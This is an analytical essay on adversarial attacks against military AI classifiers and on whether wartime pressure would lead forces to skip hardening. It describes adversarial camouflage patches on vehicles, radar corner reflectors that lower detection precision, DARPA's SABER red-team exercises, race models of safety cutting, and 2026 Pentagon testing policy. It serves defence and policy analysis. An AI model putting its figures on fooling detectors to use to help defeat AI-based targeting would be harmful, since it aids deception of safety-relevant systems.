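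Their main field test used a Jeep in the high desert. They designed printed patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors, attached them to the Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. On a computer, the patches had reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches still caused errors at about 100 feet, where the software detected one Jeep as two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the patches stopped working.

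A surveillance aircraft might film from 25,000 feet and 250 kilometers away. The RAND researchers estimate that a patch would then have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules it out for anything that moves.

This objection is weaker for a small attack drone, which flies low and ends up very close to its target. A patch that works only within 100 feet might still make the drone lose the truck in its last seconds of flight, though it would already have found the truck by then.

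Zhang and colleagues also argue that fooling a detector most of the time isn't enough. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works in 99 percent of frames would reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for software to track it. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, because the patch, the light and the angle barely change between frames, so a detector could miss the vehicle for much longer stretches.

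In radar images, they simulated a one-foot corner reflector in the middle of each vehicle. This lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56 percent under the same attack. They call reflectors a poor tactical choice because retraining counters them and the bright spots attract attention. But retraining is a simple form of hardening, and they don't report how the retrained detector did on images without reflectors, so G is 24 points and C is unknown.

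Cruder methods sometimes worked better than adversarial attacks. A system that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 percent of the time on unaltered recordings. A well-known adversarial attack lowered that to 70 percent, adding static lowered it to 56, and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32. The comparison is a little unfair, since the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, but it suggests that an enemy may prefer methods that adversarial training doesn't cover.

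Keeping a model secret helped only modestly in a test on CIFAR-10. A small standard network's accuracy fell from 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker had a copy of it, and to 18 percent when he had neither its design nor its training data. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker's own training images may have been unusually similar to the defender's. The National Academies committee was more optimistic about secrecy, finding that attacks requiring free access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system. But it warned that attacks developed on one model may carry over to another, and that camouflage requires no access to the model.

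A force can wait for an attack and then retrain its models instead of hardening them in advance. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They say engineers could take days to weeks to develop a fix, and they expect the software update to reach the field within hours after that. The time needed to notice the attack is much less predictable, and they say it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. An enemy who hides his vehicles well could go on doing so for a long time.

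The study covered neither decoys, which are meant to cause false alarms, nor attacks through a computer network. Decoys matter for the break-even rate because they let an enemy alter more of a drone's view than just his own vehicles.

### What DARPA is trying to find out

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is more cautious than RAND about how much anyone knows. DARPA says in its description of the *SABER* program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", because the military has little ability to test fielded systems for these weaknesses and nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled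 the data and could inspect the model.

SABER is meant to fill this gap by building a red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of about two years, with four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a similar round with drones and a final stage for writing up the lessons. The ground vehicles carry ordinary cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will have to consider several sensors and will receive varying amounts of information about the systems it attacks. The exercises could therefore test two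 of RAND's main conclusions, that extra sensors and secrecy both make an attack harder.

As of early October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If it runs its full term, the work will continue into 2028.

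The results may supply only some of the numbers in the break-even formula. DARPA asked bidders for ways to attack existing systems, so the exercises should show how far a fielded model's accuracy falls and how much effort an attack takes. Finding C and G would also require testing a hardened version of the same model with and without an attack. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the program, told SIGNAL Media that people thinking about AI security have focused too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. If the red team succeeds mostly by jamming a data link, adversarial training would not have helped. No exercise can measure how often a particular enemy would attack, so a force has to estimate that from intelligence.

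## Whether wartime pressure would cut robustness

The break-even rate determines when hardening would reduce a force's errors. Even then, a force at war may skip hardening, because it is competing with an opponent and because commanders act on what they can observe. Formal models of technology races address the pressure from competition.

### Racing for a dangerous technology

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful new military technology, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. State i starts with a research capability $x_i$ and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety uses up capability, so the state's performance in the race is $k_i = x_i - s_i$. State 1 wins with probability

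$$P_1=\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1}+e^{m k_2}}$$

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. When m is large, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability $s_i$ it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and avoids disaster. The number η measures enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's success. State 1 therefore maximizes

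$$s_1P_1+(1-\eta)\,s_2P_2$$

Cutting safety makes state 1 more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. If η is close to zero, the state is almost as happy for its rival to win safely as to win itself, so it has no reason to cut safety. If η is 1, a safe victory for the rival is as bad for the state as a disaster.

If two states are equally capable and know it, these formulas give each a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. In a highly decisive race (m = 10) between bitter enemies (η = 0.9), each state chooses a safety level of 0.22, which means a 78 percent chance of disaster. If η is 0.2 instead, both choose full safety.

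Enmity can be high because the states are already hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the US government, which overrode some of J. Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb for fear that Germany would build one first. They presume it would have taken fewer risks in a race with Britain. Enmity can also be high because the technology would greatly change the balance of power. A new fighter jet or tank changes it only a little, so they expect little corner-cutting on those, even between bitter rivals. A better truck classifier is closer to a new jet than to the atomic bomb in how much it would change the balance of power.

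The danger also depends on what each state knows about the other. The race is most dangerous between closely matched states if capabilities are public, but if they are secret, the danger comes from states that believe they are weak. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

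*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the weaker side is not very capable, the weaker side holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker side is not far behind, it uses the technology despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the public version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, catching up makes things worse. Hostility encourages corner-cutting in both models, but a force can't tell from them whether catching up with its enemy would reduce corner-cutting.

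### How safer technology can invite more risk

Making a technology safer doesn't always make its users safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related race model, explains this as risk compensation. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build the same system at lower risk, or a more capable but riskier one. Competition favors the more capable system. People who feel protected by seatbelts and bicycle helmets take more risks, which cancels some of the benefit, but a race between companies may cancel all of it.

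The exception is a company that has already pushed performance as far as is practical. It can't convert extra safety into performance, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Small safety improvements may therefore help most where developers care least about safety. In the model, a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this unlikely in practice because the assumptions it requires are too restrictive.

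A drone unit could compensate in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard classifier gets every attacked vehicle wrong, but an operator checks every target and catches four out of five errors, leaving 20 percent of attacked vehicles misclassified. The force then buys a hardened model that gets only 25 percent of attacked vehicles wrong, and removes the operator so that the drone can strike faster. The share left misclassified rises from 20 to 25 percent, so the force has traded the whole gain in robustness, and slightly more, for speed.

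### When a failure hurts only its owner

The disaster in these models hurts both sides. A deceived classifier mainly hurts the force that relies on it and helps the enemy, although it may also kill civilians. That changes the incentives, and a small change to the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how. Let s be the probability that a system resists deception, and suppose that a deceived system hands the advantage to the other side. State 1's chance of coming out ahead is then

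$$W_1=s_1P_1+(1-s_2)P_2$$

For two equally capable states, the best choice is now

$$s=\frac12+\frac1m$$

provided m is at least 2. Enmity has dropped out of the answer. Only victory and defeat are left as outcomes, and higher stakes don't change which choice makes victory most likely.

| Who a failure hurts | Enmity (η) | Safety chosen when m = 5 (%) | Safety chosen when m = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
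| Both sides | 0.9 | 44 | 22 |
| Both sides | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| Both sides | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| The owner only | Any | 70 | 60 |

Bitter enemies would therefore protect their systems better against deception than against a shared disaster. This supports part of the military argument, since each side adds some robustness without being told to. But each still leaves its systems with a 30 or 40 percent chance of failing, because adding more robustness would lose it more victories through reduced performance than it would gain.

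The calculation also assumes that both sides expect every system to face an attack. If both expected attacks on only half of their systems, they would choose a level of 10 percent instead of 60 when m is 10. If they expected attacks on fewer than about 45 percent, they would choose no robustness. The drop is steep partly because the model makes performance very valuable. At m = 10, giving up 0.1 of safety multiplies the odds of winning by 2.7. A real force might react less sharply, but it can still cut robustness too far while trying to win if it underestimates how often it will face attacks.

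### What a program office measures

An office under pressure to deliver will find robustness the easiest thing to give up, because testers have to attack the model to measure it, while everyone can see a late delivery or a drop in clean accuracy. US policy in 2026 has added to that pressure.

The Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on January 9, 2026, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. One of them is the AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the government's new name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He orders seven leading projects to show progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must measure how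 fast these projects deploy AI, and rank other AI projects by speed and impact. It must also measure how much people use each system and how the system affects missions, and these figures will largely determine future funding.

Hegseth also sets two "primary" criteria for buying models. One is that suppliers can deliver their latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. The other is "objectivity", by which he means the absence of ideological tuning. The public text includes no measure of resistance to attack. A project leader who spent two months hardening a model and testing it against a red team would score worse on speed and might gain nothing on any other measure.

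In the terms of the race models, Hegseth is describing a contest with a high m, the kind in which states give up the most safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states' beliefs about m affect their choices. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can needlessly add to the risk.

The memorandum's best-known sentence states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment." This is weak evidence about whether militaries would cut robustness, because a commander could accept some risk of misalignment and still insist on protection from enemy deception.

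Hegseth also writes that the leading commercial models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", which implies that robustness comes with each new version. OpenAI's results on longer reasoning partly support that view for language models, but image models still lose clean accuracy when developers harden them.

Another part of the strategy could favor robustness. Swarm Forge, one of the seven projects, has combat units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it. A unit whose job is to defeat AI would probably try paint and decoys quite soon. But Hegseth also wants forces to send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". That amounts to retraining models after an attack instead of hardening them beforehand, which gives a force another reason to avoid long adversarial training.

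### What Hegseth said about testing

Three days later, Hegseth presented the strategy in a speech at SpaceX in Texas. According to Lopez's official news account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he spoke of barriers to data sharing, authority to operate, test and evaluation, and contracting, and said "we are blowing up these barriers". This could be a promise to do away with testing, as critics might read it, or to remove whatever slows testing down.

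The memorandum makes the less charitable reading more likely. Its list of "blockers" includes certification and test and evaluation, and ends with "other" policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing inhibits them too. But Hegseth did not propose to abolish testing. The board he set up to remove barriers can waive only non-statutory requirements, and in the same speech he said that responsible AI includes AI "employed securely". A program office would reasonably conclude that it still has to test, and that time spent on testing will count against the office.

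The department had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon expected this to save more than $300 million a year. The order wasn't aimed at AI, and the armed services carry out most of the tests. But attacking a classifier competently takes specialists, and the office now has fewer people to notice when a service hasn't tested its classifiers that way.

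Less than six months before the cut, the same office had issued the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Sean Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, argues that the manual does not require a red team to attack the model as a formal phase of testing. A system could therefore pass every test, including tests on unfamiliar inputs, and still be easy to deceive on purpose. Courtney wants every AI program to be required to pass a red-team phase.

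Official guidance does support some adversarial testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes it among the recommended methods for tests during development. In 2023, the National Academies had advised the Air Force to add attacks on the AI component to its ordinary cybersecurity tests. Jamison (2026) reports that the department has since issued a manual on cyber testing during development, which covers all its systems. However, the guidebook's methods are only recommendations, and a cyber test can examine a drone's software and data links thoroughly without checking whether paint on a truck would fool the drone's image recognition.

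Testing also has to fit the timetable. Courtney says the approval needed to run a system on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, while the strategy allows 30 days from a model's release to its deployment. He proposes sorting systems by risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis or logistics would get a 15-day review if another service had already approved them. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still go through the full process. That would protect the drone's classifier from the 30-day deadline, provided officials put it in the highest-risk category.

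### What Congress requires

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, instead adds requirements for AI security. According to Courtney, Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on the security of its AI systems. Section 1513 calls for a security framework that builds on the department's existing cybersecurity rules, including the certification program for contractors. Section 1533 sets up a team to develop standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, with a framework due by June 2027.

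Hegseth's board can't waive these duties because they are in a statute, though it could waive much of what the department's own manuals add to them. The act therefore requires a minimum of attention to AI security even when the department is under pressure to move fast.

Section 1512 may not protect much adversarial training. The threats that Courtney lists from it are mostly attacks on software and language models: tampering with a model, stealing it, leaking its data, corrupting its supply chain, jailbreaking it and injecting prompts. Camouflage that fools a camera is not on the list. The department could still cover camouflage in its policy, but a program office could also address the listed threats with access controls and supplier checks, which don't reduce the classifier's clean accuracy.

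Any hardening that results from the act would be poor evidence for step five of the military argument, in which forces buy robustness unprompted, because Congress would have prompted the hardening.

### Research money and civilian practice

But the Pentagon has paid for robustness research without being forced to. In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program that paid university and company researchers to develop defenses and tools for testing them. The tools include Armory, which runs standard attacks against a defended model. The researchers also extended IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defenses. In 2024, DARPA passed the results to the CDAO.

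GARD shows that the military took the danger seriously years before any known battlefield attack on a neural network. But a program office loses no accuracy or time when DARPA funds a laboratory, and having a testing tool doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The office that received GARD's tools in 2024 now has to measure deployment speed every month. A year after the transfer, DARPA said the SABER program was necessary because the military could hardly test its fielded systems for vulnerability to such attacks.

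Civilian firms give a rough idea of what organizations do when nobody makes them harden their models. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and the share may have fallen since then because language models have made attacks on AI much better known.

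Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Organizations that had been exposed to threats, or thought they were likely targets, had more defenses in place. The survey can't prove that the threats led to the defenses, since a firm with better defenses may also detect more attacks. But the result is consistent with the calculation above, in which the expected attack rate strongly affects how much protection a force chooses.

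Militaries probably find it easier than most firms to think of themselves as targets, because they exist to fight enemies. That may be enough for them to fund GARD. But a commander would accept a classifier with worse test scores only if he or she believed the enemy would soon attack that particular model.

### Drones on a cable

In the war in Ukraine, both sides accepted worse drone performance in exchange for protection against jamming. This is only an analogy, because the protection has nothing to do with machine learning. Many attack drones send video by radio to an operator, who steers them into the target, and jamming cuts the radio link. In 2024, Russian forces began to use drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which carries the video and commands and is unaffected by radio jammers. Ukrainian forces later adopted them too.

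Ordinary coated optical fiber weighs about 70 grams per kilometer, so 10 kilometers weigh about 0.7 kilograms and 20 kilometers about 1.4, without the spool and its housing. If a drone can lift 3 kilograms, the fiber alone takes up 23 percent of its payload at 10 kilometers and 47 percent at 20. The drone also can't fly farther than the fiber reaches, and the fiber can snag or break.

If a drone's value is proportional to the explosive it carries, these figures imply that the 10-kilometer fiber is worthwhile once jamming stops more than roughly 23 percent of radio-controlled drones, and the 20-kilometer fiber once jamming stops more than roughly 47 percent. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was only one of the causes,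 but losses that high help explain why units would give up payload to use fiber.

The case is weaker support for hardening than it seems, because the fiber removes the weakness that jammers exploit, while adversarial training gives only partial protection against the attacks it anticipates. Jamming is also obvious, whereas the crew's painted truck gives no warning. During jamming, the operator sees the picture break up within seconds, and after a few such losses the whole unit knows what is happening.

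### The fighter without armor

Japan's Zero fighter is an analogy for the opposite choice. The Japanese Navy settled the plane's requirements in October 1937, three months after full-scale war with China began. It wanted a carrier aircraft that was fast, climbed quickly and could stay in the air for six hours or more with an extra fuel tank. The available engines produced less than 1,000 horsepower, so Jiro Horikoshi's design team at Mitsubishi saved weight wherever it could. The early Zero had no pilot armor and no self-sealing fuel tanks, whose lining closes over bullet holes.

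The Zero weighed about 1,700 kilograms empty, roughly a metric ton less than the US Navy's F4F-4 Wildcat, and could fly about 3,000 kilometers. From 1940, Zeros fought older aircraft over China and lost hardly any air battles. Armor would have added weight with little benefit there, because few opponents ever got into a position to hit them. In the terms used for classifiers, the attack rate was below break-even.

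During 1942, American pilots learned to counter Japan's Zero fighter by avoiding turning fights, diving on it from above and covering one another in pairs. A short burst of fire could set a Zero alight. In July, US forces recovered a nearly intact one from Akutan Island in Alaska, and test flights that autumn revealed more of its limits. Zeros with armor behind the pilot did not enter production until 1944.

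Slow learning explains only part of that delay. Japanese pilots could see their comrades' aircraft burn, but the Zero's engine had little power to spare for extra weight, and Japan was slow to produce a successor. Similarly, a drone designed around a small standard classifier could lack the computing capacity for a larger, hardened network if the force later wanted one. Including spare capacity in the first design would leave room for that network but raise the cost of every drone.

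Leaving out the armor gave Japan a fighter of exceptional range for the first months of the Pacific war, when range mattered a great deal, so it was not simply a mistake. A force that expects a short war might likewise give up robustness, and do well if the war is short.

### How soon a force finds out

A unit whose drones are jammed notices the problem within seconds and can trace it to a cause within days. Weak opposition hid the Zero's problem for more than a year, until losses revealed it. Both forces eventually added protection, and the one that learned of its problem sooner also had a remedy it could add to existing drones.

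A force whose classifier misses disguised trucks might take longer than either to find out, because the missed trucks leave no wreckage and no broken video link. The enemy who painted them also has good reason to keep the success quiet, and could save the pattern for an important operation. Decoys are easier to discover, because a drone that strikes one leaves debris that someone may photograph.

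A force can shorten the delay without hardening the classifier. It could have people review a random sample of the footage in which the classifier found no trucks, or compare the drone's reports with what ground troops later find in the same place. Reviewing one hour in every hundred would take analysts' time but wouldn't lower clean accuracy. It would also give the force its first real estimate of the attack rate, at least for disguises that people can see through.
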